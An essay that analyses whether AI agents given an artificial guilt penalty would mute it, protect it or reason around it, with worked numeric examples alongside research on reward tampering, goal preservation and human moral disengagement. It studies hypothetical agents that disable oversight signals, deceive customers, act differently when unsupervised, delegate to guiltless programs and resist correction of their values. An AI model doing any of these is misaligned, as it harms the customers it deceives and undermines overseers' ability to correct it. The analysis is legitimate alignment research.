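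Suppose an agent's guilt rises whenever it deceives a customer. It might conclude that it should avoid deceiving customers, or that it should avoid high guilt readings. While the signal works, both explanations fit everything the agent has seen, and both lead it to be honest. The agent could test them by muting the signal and deceiving one customer. If the reading stays at zero, the result fits the second explanation but not the first, which predicted guilt. A curious agent could therefore come to aim at the reading, a goal nobody gave it.

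The experiment would mislead the agent only if the agent took every reading at face value. A person who unplugged a smoke alarm and then lit a fire wouldn't conclude that fires are harmless when the alarm is silent, because the person already knows what the alarm is for and why fires are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues' agent, however, has to use the signal itself to learn what the signal is for.

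The argument also depends on what the agent can do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* summarises some of the paper's assumptions, including that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game. For guilt, the opponent would be whoever maintains the signal. Another of the assumptions fails if the agent has only a restricted set of actions, as Mehta and Shah's gambling agents did.

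The possible consequences go beyond broken norms. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that, if their assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving no energy for things like growing food.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid the problem, including agents that imitate people and "myopic" agents, which look only a short way ahead. They raise concerns about each. A very short-sighted agent won't give up 3 now to avoid guilt later, so it leaves the guilt signal alone. But it also ignores guilt it would feel only after breaking the norm, so that guilt doesn't deter it from breaking the norm.

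### Paul Brand's artificial pain

People have faced a similar choice with a warning system outside their own nerves. After the Second World War, the surgeon Paul Brand began treating leprosy patients in India. According to Hektoen International (2017), the prevailing view at the time was that leprosy made the flesh rot and fall off. Brand saw his patients walk on badly wounded feet and put their hands into live coals without flinching. He began to suspect that the disease had taken away their sense of pain, so they didn't notice small injuries, which then became infected. In Christianity Today, he wrote that people with leprosy "lack an internal system to warn them of danger".

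Researchers spent years trying to replace the feeling that people lose through conditions such as leprosy or diabetes. They built computerised gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger in real time. Brand described the work in *The Gift Nobody Wants*, his 1993 memoir with Yancey. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern.net, summarises his account.

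Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit, while the damage would come later. The researchers then added electric shocks, which were harder to ignore. Brand saw patients switch the system off, do the dangerous thing, and then switch it back on. According to the essay, Brand regarded this as the ultimate cause of the project's failure.

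The rule from the worked example fits both stages. A warning light or buzzer is easy to ignore, so *g* was close to zero and patients carried on openly. The shocks raised *g* above the burden of using the switch, so patients used it. The system didn't stop patients from doing something they wanted to do at either stage, and a stronger shock would only have given them more reason to turn it off.

But the patients turned the system back on, which suggests that they wanted its protection and were making an exception for one act. If they had cared only about avoiding shocks, they would have left it off. Their reason for turning it back on was selfish, since the gloves and socks protected their own hands and feet. Guilt mainly protects other people, so an agent that muted its guilt to cheat a customer might have no comparable reason to restore it.

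The patients may also have found the system easy to switch off because they thought of it as equipment. The essay argues that natural pain protects people partly because they cannot turn it off at will. An artificial agent's guilt might resemble the glove, since engineers would add it to a system that already worked and could probably disable it without damaging anything else. But if training had built guilt into the same network that makes the agent's decisions, it might be much harder for the agent to switch off.

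### What the agent wants, and what it knows

Most of these agents are defined as wanting a good reading. Everitt and Hutter compare their reinforcement learning agent with a "utility agent", which judges an action by the state of the world it leads to. The utility agent wants a winning position on the chessboard and gains nothing from a sensor that falsely reports one. Everitt and Hutter relate the difference to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that would give a person the most pleasant delusions while making that person useless to the real world. Of the two agents, only the reinforcement learning agent would enter the machine.

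If the agent in the worked example counted the harm to the customer as a loss of 15, muting its guilt would not remove that loss. The agent would gain 10 from cheating, lose 15 from the harm and lose 3 from the muting, ending at −8. But someone has to specify what counts as harm in terms the agent can apply, which is difficult. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that such an agent needs an accurate model of the world, though it argues that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

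An agent that treats guilt as evidence about right and wrong could still tamper with it, so a designer can't rely on this approach alone to avoid specifying harm. Everitt and Hutter show the problem with a basic value-learning agent, which uses each reward to update its beliefs about what is truly valuable but trusts the reading even after altering the sensor. Its calculation then reduces to that of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. With guilt, it would mute the signal and take the lack of guilt as evidence that it had done nothing wrong.

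Everitt and Hutter propose forbidding actions after which the agent's predicted readings no longer match its beliefs about value. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a sales tactic is wrong. It should then expect a 50% chance of feeling guilty if it uses the tactic. If it plans to mute the guilt signal first, it expects no guilt, and this mismatch rules out the plan. They compare muting to checking the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

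In Everitt and Hutter's model, which covers a single action and a single reward, this restriction removes the incentive to tamper. The designer doesn't have to list every form of tampering, but must give the agent initial beliefs about value that agree with its predictions about untampered rewards. They leave open how to do this reliably. They also assume that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it, so their result doesn't cover a guilt signal that has weakened during training.

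An agent trained with penalties therefore won't necessarily aim at a low reading or want to silence the signal. An agent that has always earned its reward through honest sales may acquire a habit of honesty. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect a capable agent to consider the reading as a possible goal, but an agent that already strongly preferred honesty might not adopt that goal.

The argument also requires the agent to know that it can mute its guilt. Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has explored enough to assign the delusion box the probability their proof requires. Real agents can miss profitable options, as the learners in *NormGym* did. An agent that explored as poorly could leave its guilt alone only because it had never found a way to mute it, but an agent that can read its own code might not need to explore to find one.

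## The view that an agent will protect its guilt

An agent might also choose not to mute its guilt, even if it found a way to. Suppose a sales agent cares about treating customers honestly and foresees that it would start cheating them if its guilt were gone. It wants to avoid that, so it leaves the guilt alone. On this view, a more capable agent is less likely to tamper with its guilt, because it can better predict what it would do without guilt.

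In the worked example, muting the guilt and then breaking the norm was worth 7 because the agent counted only the guilt it would register at the time, which was none. A current-utility agent judges every future by the values it has now, including futures in which its values have changed. If its present values count breaking the norm as a loss of 15, muting the guilt and breaking the norm is worth 10 − 15 − 3 = −8, as it was for the agent that counted the harm to the customer. The current-utility agent therefore declines.

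| Option | Judged by the guilt it will register | Judged by its present penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0 |
| Break the norm openly | −5 | −5 |
| Mute the signal, then break the norm | 7 | −8 |

This agent never gains by muting its guilt, since *u* − *g* − *c* is always lower than the *u* − *g* it would get from breaking the norm without muting. The strength of the guilt therefore matters again, and a designer doesn't have to make muting difficult. The earlier agent came out 20 ahead after five violations by permanently deleting the signal at a loss of 30. A current-utility agent values each of those violations at −5, so with the loss of 30 it values the whole plan at −55.

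### Why an agent would preserve its goals

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions, the rules that score how desirable each outcome is. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that a system that changes its own software changes everything it will do afterwards. Even a slight change to its goals could therefore make its whole future worse, judged by its current goals. For example, a book-loving agent that took a suggestion from an arsonist might end up burning books.

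Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. An agent might add a taste for retribution to its utility function and show its rivals the change to deter them from harming it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds cases in which an agent changes its goals under pressure. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its goals than be destroyed. Similarly, a sales agent might agree to give up its guilt about selling one product if its owner threatened to replace it with a program that had no scruples at all.

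In the best-known illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. *Preference stability* explains that he refuses because he expects that he would then murder people, which he regards as bad. He might feel no regret afterwards, but he is deciding with the values he has before he takes the pill. The forum contributor erratio describes a version closer to removing guilt, in which the pill makes murder seem acceptable but leaves Gandhi's other values alone, and Gandhi would refuse that pill too.

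Gandhi can refuse the pill only if he knows what it does. *Preference stability* notes that less advanced agents might not understand which changes to themselves lead to which outcomes. Such an agent could edit itself to run faster and lose its guilt as a side effect.

A smaller dose is also harder to refuse. In *The tale of Gandhi and the devil*, an elderly Gandhi considers giving up 20 per cent of his goodness for money. The money could do a lot of good, and he doesn't think the loss would make him actively evil.

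A series of such bargains could leave an agent with an outcome it would have rejected at the start. An agent with guilt of 15 for breaking a norm would still refuse a gain of 10 if the guilt fell to 12, so it accepts a payment of 1 to let it fall that far. Someone then offers it 3 to let the guilt fall to 9, after which it will break the norm once. The agent judges this second deal by its current penalty of 12, which makes the deal worth 3 + 10 − 12 = 1, and accepts. By the original penalty of 15, the second deal is worth −2 and the two together are worth −1. The agent could have avoided this by foreseeing the second offer and turning down the first.

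### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent would preserve its goals. In their model, every action affects the world and selects the utility function the agent will use next. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which overstates what a real agent could do. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

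Everitt and colleagues describe a "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to install a function that gives everything a score of 1. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface, types a command that installs such a function, and no longer needs to win. A hedonistic agent with a guilt term would set the penalty to zero for every act. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score.

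The "ignorant" agent judges outcomes by its present utility function, but it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. It therefore forecasts the same outcome whether or not it modifies itself, and is indifferent between the two. It would not set out to delete its guilt, but it might do so while clearing disk space and expect to go on behaving honestly.

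The "realistic" agent judges outcomes by its present utility function and correctly predicts how its altered self would act. It keeps its penalty because it predicts that a version without one would break the norm. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent starts out choosing optimally, every action its later versions actually take will also be optimal by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its guilt calculation to run faster. The designer doesn't have to punish self-modification, which helps because a rule that forbids the harmful changes and allows the useful ones would be hard to write.

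Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since they are defined that way. The proof also covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to the information that goes into it. The realistic chess player would not rewrite its goal, but it might alter the chess program to receive a high reward without winning. Likewise, a realistic agent whose goal is a low guilt reading would keep that goal and tamper with the sensor, like the agents that used the delusion box. The figure of −8 in the table therefore depends on the agent counting the breach itself as a loss, not just the reading that a breach normally produces.

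Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to pursue any goal it still has. By the time Gandhi starts killing people, he no longer has the goal that the killing defeats. This undermines the claim that every rational agent must protect its guilt. It doesn't affect the realistic agent, which refuses to give up its guilt because of how it scores the future when it decides. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors allowed that an agent that believes an act is wrong might have a reason not to become an agent that will do it. Such an agent is close to one that cares about a norm.

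### What training teaches an agent to want

Everitt and colleagues stipulate how each agent values its future, whereas most artificial agents get their values, if they have any, from training. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not usually produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

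His argument begins with credit assignment, the part of learning that identifies which thoughts and decisions led to a reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While it works, the robot is probably processing information about the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens the routines that do this. The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them.

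The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. Since it has come to value clearing up rubbish, it does not press the button.

A penalty would weaken the decisions that led to it. If guilt follows each lie to a customer, training makes the thoughts that led to lying less influential, and honest ways of selling replace them. The trained agent may avoid lying without caring about its guilt reading. It then has nothing to gain from muting the signal, and if it expects that muting it would lead to more lying, it has a reason to leave the signal alone.

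Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as an empty floor or a finished task. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making them care mainly about it. Cohen and colleagues expect a curious agent to test whether its goal is the reward or the thing that accompanies it. In Turner's account, an agent that already wants to clear up rubbish has no need to run that test.

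Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, similarly expects trained agents to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before the reward, and not primarily the reward itself. In his example, an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The agent will probably want the button pressed and may seize control of it. But it won't necessarily break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it understands the wiring. In the same way, a person can know how an addictive drug works and still not want to take it.

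Byrnes adds that an agent which did short-circuit the wire would learn from the result and want to do it again. So this protection works when the agent foresees that an action would mute its guilt, but may fail if the agent mutes its guilt by accident while exploring.

What the agent learns to avoid also depends on what comes just before the guilt. If the signal rises when a customer complains, an agent of the kind Byrnes describes might come to dislike complaints more than cheating. It would then leave the signal alone and hide its cheating from its victims.

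Turner limits his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't have it plan with a model of the world. The argument therefore doesn't cover Ring and Orseau's agents, which plan for reward by definition. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

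He also concedes that, given a choice between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza, most people would probably take the pleasure. If people care that much about how eating feels, some probably also care about the guilt they feel after doing wrong, apart from the wrong itself.

### An agent that checks what it is about to learn

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a learner that uses its current values to decide what to learn from. They aimed to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns more of the reward it observes while doing worse at the intended task.

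The agent first trains on experience that contains no hacking, learning to predict rewards and the return from its actions. These two estimates serve as its current values. Later, when the agent receives a reward that differs from its prediction, the program makes two copies of it. The program trains one copy with the new experience and one without, for 5,000 steps by default. It then has both perform the task and scores their performance by the original agent's current values. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

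Opryshko and colleagues tested this on four small grid games and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The closest case to a norm is the game Absent Supervisor, in which the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden square. In the preliminary training, a supervisor is always present and crossing always brings a penalty. In the full game, the supervisor is absent half the time, and crossing then brings no penalty. An ordinary learner learns to cross when the supervisor is absent. The agent with the check predicts that learning from an unpunished crossing would make it cross more often, scores that as worse, and keeps avoiding the square.

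In all seven tasks, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true objective. Without the preliminary training, it did no better than an ordinary learner. In one of the grid games, 300 steps of preliminary training were enough for every run to avoid hacking. The check slowed training on the simulated robots by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2.

Much of the benefit came from the sound values the agent had learned beforehand. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and trained the agent on its original, frozen reward predictions, it matched the agent trained on the true objective in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, one of the two exceptions, nine of the ten runs without the check did worse than the worst run of the agent trained on the true objective.

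Looking only one step ahead did not reliably prevent hacking. A single update barely changes the agent's behaviour, and by the time the behaviour does change, the agent's values have already shifted so that it approves. The same thing happened to the agent that traded away its guilt a little at a time. Training the two copies for thousands of steps lets the agent judge the eventual change by the values it had beforehand.

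The check also depends on how well the agent understands its situation. Raising the number of supervisors from one to ten made the check less consistent, even though it changed only how the game looked. In another game, stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato plant. The method worked there only because the researchers gave it a model of the real garden for scoring the copies.

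Opryshko and colleagues wrote the check and made every agent run it, so the agents did not decide to protect their values. The results support the idea that an agent's present values can filter out harmful changes, but they don't show that a capable agent would set up such a check itself. The check also preserves bad values as readily as good ones. Opryshko and colleagues mention the boat-racing program that circles for bonus points. The check would not stop it from circling if it had already learned to value the bonuses.

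### Guilt that the agent does not endorse

This argument assumes that the 15 points of guilt are part of what the current-utility agent values. An engineer who adds a guilt term may only have attached a penalty that the agent would rather avoid. A person with a headache who judges by her present values still takes a painkiller, because she minds the pain and the pill removes it. If guilt is like a headache to the agent, its present values favour muting it, and muting the guilt and violating the norm is worth 7 again.

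Omohundro considers a similar case, in which engineers make an AI system feel nauseous whenever it thinks about changing its own code. He expects the system to treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do what it can't do itself. An agent that feels guilty about lying could similarly hand its sales calls to a program that feels no guilt.

People also want to get rid of guilt they consider irrational. A woman who grew up in a strict household may still feel guilty when she rests on a Sunday, long after she stopped believing that resting is wrong. If a therapist could remove the feeling, she would probably accept, and she wouldn't think she had betrayed her values. But she might well refuse to lose her guilt about lying to her sister. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes a similar distinction about a pill that would replace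 a man's attachments with others that would make him better off. On its view, he shouldn't take the pill if he regards his present attachments as important and worth honouring.

One reply is that training can turn an imposed penalty into a value. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Alexander relays an account from psychology in which children whose parents punish them for stealing learn some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". A few learn only the second, but most develop a real aversion to stealing that grows into a sense of ethics. Turner and Byrnes describe how an artificial learner might develop a similar aversion.

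The reply is plausible for agents that learn from the penalty, such as those of Nguyen and colleagues. It is much less plausible for Arkin and Ulam's military robot, because nothing in the design teaches the robot to care about the damage that raises its guilt. Even when an agent does learn from guilt, good conduct in training won't show whether it cares about the harm it does or only about getting caught, because either concern would make it behave well while someone is watching.

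If a consistent agent learns to value the norm separately from the guilt, it has no reason to protect the guilt signal, except perhaps as a warning about breaches it might otherwise overlook. Suppose it counts a breach as a loss of 12, apart from any guilt. Breaking the norm for a gain of 10 is then worth −2 even with the signal off, so the agent doesn't need the guilt. If it counts the breach as a loss of only 6, breaking the norm with the signal muted is worth 10 − 6 − 3 = 1, so it has a reason to mute the signal.

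Guilt is more useful to an agent that expects to be tempted. Such an agent might count a breach as a loss of 12 when it is thinking clearly, but only 6 when a sale is within reach. While it is thinking clearly, it has a reason to keep the guilt, which will stop it from doing something it now rejects. Once the sale is within reach, it has a reason to mute the guilt, much as Brand's patients did with their warning system. An agent that understood this about itself would want to be unable to mute its guilt.

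If training produces an agent that fully endorses its guilt, the designers may find it hard to correct their mistakes. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist changes to a badly specified utility function. It may also modify itself to stop learning if it expects learning to change what it values. Mehta and Shah's measured weight was very uncertain, and an agent that had come to endorse it would have a reason to resist replacing it with a better one.

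## The view that the agent will keep the signal and reinterpret the norm

An agent that would refuse to mute its guilt can still break a norm if it decides that the norm doesn't apply. A sales agent might believe that deceiving a customer is seriously wrong but conclude that keeping quiet about a product's fault isn't deception.

This view is based on how people handle guilt. They can rarely get rid of it, so they change the judgement that triggers it. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people argue towards a conclusion they are already inclined to reach, and researchers now look for it in language models too. An agent that reasons in language could do the same. It has to work out what a rule like "do not mislead customers" requires in each case, and it may do so by composing an argument. If its guilt depends on the argument's conclusion, anything that biases the argument also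 changes the guilt.

### Where the excuses act

Guilt stops a person only if she accepts that the act does harm, that it is wrong, that she is responsible for it, and that her discomfort is a reason not to do it. An excuse can undermine any of these beliefs.

The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza applied this idea to juvenile delinquency in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957). They argued that delinquents mostly accept the norm but learn justifications that excuse them on a particular occasion. These justifications come before the act and make it possible. Sykes and Matza compared them to the defences in criminal law, but extended further than a court would allow. Some theorists of the time thought instead that delinquents followed a code that reversed ordinary morality. Sykes and Matza replied that many delinquents feel guilty, admire honest people and treat some victims as off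 limits.

The psychologist Albert Bandura later described a similar process, which he called moral disengagement. He argued that people's moral standards restrain them only when something brings those standards to bear on what they are doing, and he listed eight ways of preventing this. His list largely overlaps with that of Sykes and Matza:

| What the person avoids accepting | Sykes and Matza | Bandura |
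|---|---|---|
| The act is wrong | Appeal to higher loyalties | Moral justification, milder words, comparison with something worse |
| She is responsible | Denial of responsibility | Shifting responsibility to an authority, spreading it across a group |
| The act does harm | Denial of injury | Ignoring or playing down the consequences |
| The victim deserves better | Denial of the victim | Dehumanising the victim, blaming the victim |

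Sykes and Matza's fifth technique, condemning the condemners, doesn't fit the table. A boy who says the police are all corrupt hasn't made theft look any better, though he may care less what they think of him.

A sales agent could use most of these excuses. It might reason that its owner wrote the script, that another program approved the message, or that the customer can easily afford the loss. Some of these claims may be true and may even be good excuses.

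In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, also from 1957, the change of attitude comes after the act. People who have acted against their own attitude feel tension, and since they can't undo the act, they can change the attitude instead. A salesman who has exaggerated to a customer may come to think that everyone expects a little exaggeration. He then sees the act as less wrong and feels less guilt the next time he exaggerates.

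### A biased estimate is enough

In the worked example, breaking the norm gains the agent 10 and guilt subtracts 15. Now suppose the guilt is proportional to *q*, the probability the agent gives to the norm applying. Breaking the norm is then worth 10 − 15*q*, which is positive when *q* is below two thirds. The agent can therefore make breaking the norm worthwhile by lowering *q*, without changing the signal, its own code or the weight of the guilt.

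| Option | Guilt of 15 | Guilt of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0 |
| Mute the signal, then break the norm | 7 | 7 |
| Break the norm, 80% sure that it applies | −2 | −70 |
| Break the norm, 60% sure that it applies | 1 | −50 |
| Break the norm, 5% sure that it applies | 9.25 | 5 |

An agent whose honest estimate is an 80 per cent chance that the sale is wrong needs to drift only to 60 per cent before it makes the sale, even though it still thinks the sale is probably wrong. If the agent is willing either to reinterpret the norm or to mute the signal, reinterpreting is the better option only if *q* falls below 20 per cent.

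Stronger guilt helps here, although it didn't help against reliable muting. The agent breaks the norm when *q* is less than *u*/*g*, the gain divided by the guilt. With guilt at 100, it has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the norm doesn't apply before breaking it. But this also makes the agent too rigid, because it will refuse even when it honestly estimates an 85 per cent chance that the case is a legitimate exception.

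A current-utility agent wouldn't plan to bias its estimate. By its honest estimate of 80 per cent, the violation is worth −2, so talking itself into the violation looks like a mistake. Any bias has to enter without the agent choosing it, and one way is through uneven effort. Suppose the agent's estimate varies each time it considers the question, and one estimate in five falls below two thirds. If the agent tries up to five times and accepts the first estimate that permits the sale, it will break the norm about 67 per cent of the time. This stopping rule biases the result even if the agent makes each estimate in good faith.

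### Judgements that follow the money

Interviews with offenders can't establish that excuses lead to offences, because an offender may invent the excuse afterwards. Some experiments provide better evidence by giving people a stake in a question of fairness and then checking whether their view of what is fair has changed. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reviews several of these experiments and distinguishes beliefs about "action-facts", such as what an act will do to someone, from beliefs about "norm-facts", such as which norm governs the act.

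In an experiment that James Konow published in 2000, people stuffed envelopes and earned credits for each letter. Everyone finished ten letters, but Konow paid some people more per letter than others and told them that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid member of each pair then divided the pair's joint earnings, keeping 59 per cent on average.

Simple greed could explain that, so Konow added a surprise second round. Each divider now split money between two strangers whose pay rates matched those in the first round. The dividers had nothing to gain, but on average they still gave more to the better-paid stranger. Konow excluded people whose choices didn't fit any version of the theory, and 39 per cent of the rest showed this bias. A control group that divided money only between strangers split it equally. The people who had first divided money for themselves seem to have adopted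 a rule that suited them and kept it when they no longer gained from it. Spiekermann allows that they may instead have sided with the stranger who resembled them.

People also misjudge which norms others accept. Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez had one person propose how to split $10 with another, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The proposer could choose an even split, an $8–$2 split in the proposer's favour, or a coin toss between those two splits. The coin toss is worth $6.50 to the proposer on average, and 81 per cent of proposers called it fair. They guessed that 76 per cent of receivers would agree, but only 51 per cent did.

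An agent that learns norms by observing a community could make the same error. It might accurately record what people do and say but still overestimate how many would approve of the exception it wants.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid guilt by not finding out whether they are hurting anyone. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one player chose between two options. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When the choosers could see both players' payoffs, 74 per cent gave up the extra dollar and chose B.

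In another version, the choosers still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but there was a 50 per cent chance that the other player's payments had been swapped, which would make A better for both. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44 per cent didn't click, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. When A did hurt the other player, only 37 per cent of all choosers picked the fair option, half the share in the transparent version.

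A chooser who cared only about how the money ended up would always click. In the worked example, an agent whose guilt matches the odds of harm will likewise check before selling. Suppose there is an even chance that a product will harm a customer, and the agent can check for free. If it checks, half the time it finds a problem and doesn't sell, for 0, and half the time it sells for 10 with no guilt, so checking is worth 5 on average. Selling without checking is worth 10 minus 7.5 for guilt, or 2.5.

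The agent would prefer not to know only if a 50% chance of harm makes it feel less than a third of its full guilt. Something similar may be true of people. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when the harm is certain. These people have reinterpreted the norm, and they can comply with it by staying ignorant. A designer could remove the incentive to stay ignorant by making the signal proportional to the probability of harm.

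Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: A comment*, suspected that people might avoid the button just to save effort or time, so they made looking and not looking equally easy. They also arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Of the choosers who could avoid the information, 53 per cent did. When the players' interests conflicted, 22 per cent of these choosers chose fairly, against 78 per cent of choosers who knew the payments. The experiment was small, with 54 students, only half of whom made choices.

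*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent avoided the information and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points. The original finding has held up, but the average drop is less than half the 37 points first reported.

It is less certain that people stay ignorant to protect their consciences. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) ran the game with a new control condition in which the chooser's payment went to a third person. The chooser had no selfish act to excuse, and anyone who wanted to look or feel fair could click and pick the fair option. Many people still didn't click. Across six studies with 6,421 people, the wish to protect one's image explained less than half as much avoidance as the usual estimation method suggests. In an earlier draft with 4,626 people,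 66 to 81 per cent of the avoidance remained in the control condition. If the same proportion applied to the 40 per cent in Vu and colleagues' pool, only about 8 to 14 people in 100 would be avoiding the information to protect their image. The other avoiders may have been lazy, inattentive or confused, or may not have wanted to trade one person's interests against another's.

An agent could also have an ordinary reason for not checking. If it sells faulty goods without looking at the fault reports, that alone doesn't show that it was avoiding guilt. Exley and Kessler's control would work for agents too. An investigator could remove the agent's gain from the sale and see whether it checks more often.

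### Blaming the guilt on a pill

Even when guilt arises, a person may not recognise it as guilt. *The role of emotion in moral socialization* (Dienstbier, 1984) describes a 1971 experiment in which Richard Dienstbier and a colleague, Munter, tested this with 105 first-year students. The students swallowed an inert pill, supposedly for a study of vision. The experimenters told some to expect trembling hands, a fast heartbeat, a flushed face and butterflies in the stomach, and the rest to expect side effects unrelated to anxiety.

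The students then took a vocabulary test so hard that nearly all of them failed. They believed that a board of psychologists might want to interview people with very low scores. Afterwards they had seven minutes with the correct answers and a pencil, but were told not to change anything. Pressure-sensitive paper recorded any changes. Of the students who expected the pill to agitate them, 49 per cent cheated, compared with 27 per cent of the others.

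Dienstbier argues that the students felt uneasy about cheating in either case, but those who could blame the unease on the pill no longer took it as a warning. In Sezer and colleagues' trial, a pill that was supposed to calm people lowered the guilt they reported. In Dienstbier's experiment, the discomfort may have been just as strong, but students who blamed it on the pill didn't treat it as a reason to stop. Dienstbier acknowledges that he couldn't rule out a difference in how agitated the two groups were.

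The effect in the first study came almost entirely from men. Dienstbier then varied how threatening the test was, and at the lower levels of threat women behaved as the men had. In a third study, with men, thinking about the symptoms made a difference only when they could blame a pill. These follow-ups are encouraging, but they came from Dienstbier's own research programme. In 1983 the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein reviewed research of this kind and found inconclusive evidence that people feel an emotion less when they blame it on something neutral, because other explanations could fit the results.

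Dienstbier's later studies went against his expectations. Across two studies, 36 per cent of students who had read a passage about temptation and moral emotion cheated, compared with 18 per cent of those who had read about an unrelated subject. He suspected that thinking about morality had made the first group notice how unfairly the board of psychologists was treating them, which would have given them an excuse to cheat. He proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, so it needs independent support.

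Moral reminders don't reliably reduce cheating either. Mazar and colleagues reported in 2008 that students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments didn't cheat when they had the chance. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found that the reminder didn't reduce cheating.

The evidence on cognitive dissonance is mixed too. Researchers usually study it by asking students to write an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, students who feel they chose freely should shift their opinion more than students who feel they had no choice. Croyle and Cooper's *Dissonance Arousal* (1983) found this shift in its first experiment. In the second, which recorded sweat responses on the skin, students who had chosen to write such essays showed more responses than the others but didn't change their opinions. Perhaps they blamed their tension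 on the recording equipment. Dienstbier describes experiments by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper in which people who could blame the tension on something irrelevant didn't change their opinions, and neither did people who had taken a tranquilliser. If so, someone who has suppressed the discomfort has no need to reinterpret the norm.

In 2024, however, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of Croyle and Cooper's first experiment, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Writing the essay shifted people's opinions more than writing a neutral one, but whether they felt free to refuse made no significant difference. People may well come to agree with what they have done, but this result casts doubt on the idea that they change their opinions to relieve dissonance.

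Some writers also count forgetting as an escape. "Unethical amnesia" is the claim that people's memories of their own misdeeds become less clear than their other memories. In 2018, Matthew Stanley and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce the effect using imagined misdeeds.

### People whom guilt still restrains

Many people don't take these escapes. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, most choosers clicked the button, and three quarters of those who then learned that A would hurt the other player chose B. About half of Dienstbier's students didn't change their answers even when they could blame a pill for how they felt.

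Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing Jail Inmates' Proneness to Shame and Guilt*, Tangney, Stuewig and colleagues (2011) tested a questionnaire that measures how prone people are to each feeling on 550 inmates held on felony charges. Among other things, they compared its scores with the inmates' empathy and their tendency to blame others.

In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney and colleagues measured these tendencies in 476 jail inmates soon after they arrived. They interviewed 332 of them a year after release and obtained official arrest records for 446. Inmates more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in that first year. Proneness to shame was not linked to reoffending overall. Inmates prone to shame tended to blame other people or circumstances, and those who did so reoffended more. After accounting for this blaming, inmates more prone to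 shame reoffended less.

Blaming others is close to what Sykes and Matza called denial of responsibility, so the study supports both halves of the argument, that guilt goes with restraint and that an excuse deflecting responsibility goes with reoffending. The study also improves on Mann and colleagues' survey, which asked each person about expected guilt and misconduct at one sitting. This study measured guilt first and used arrest records as a check. But it didn't assign inmates to feel guilty, so those who did may have differed in other ways that kept them out of trouble.

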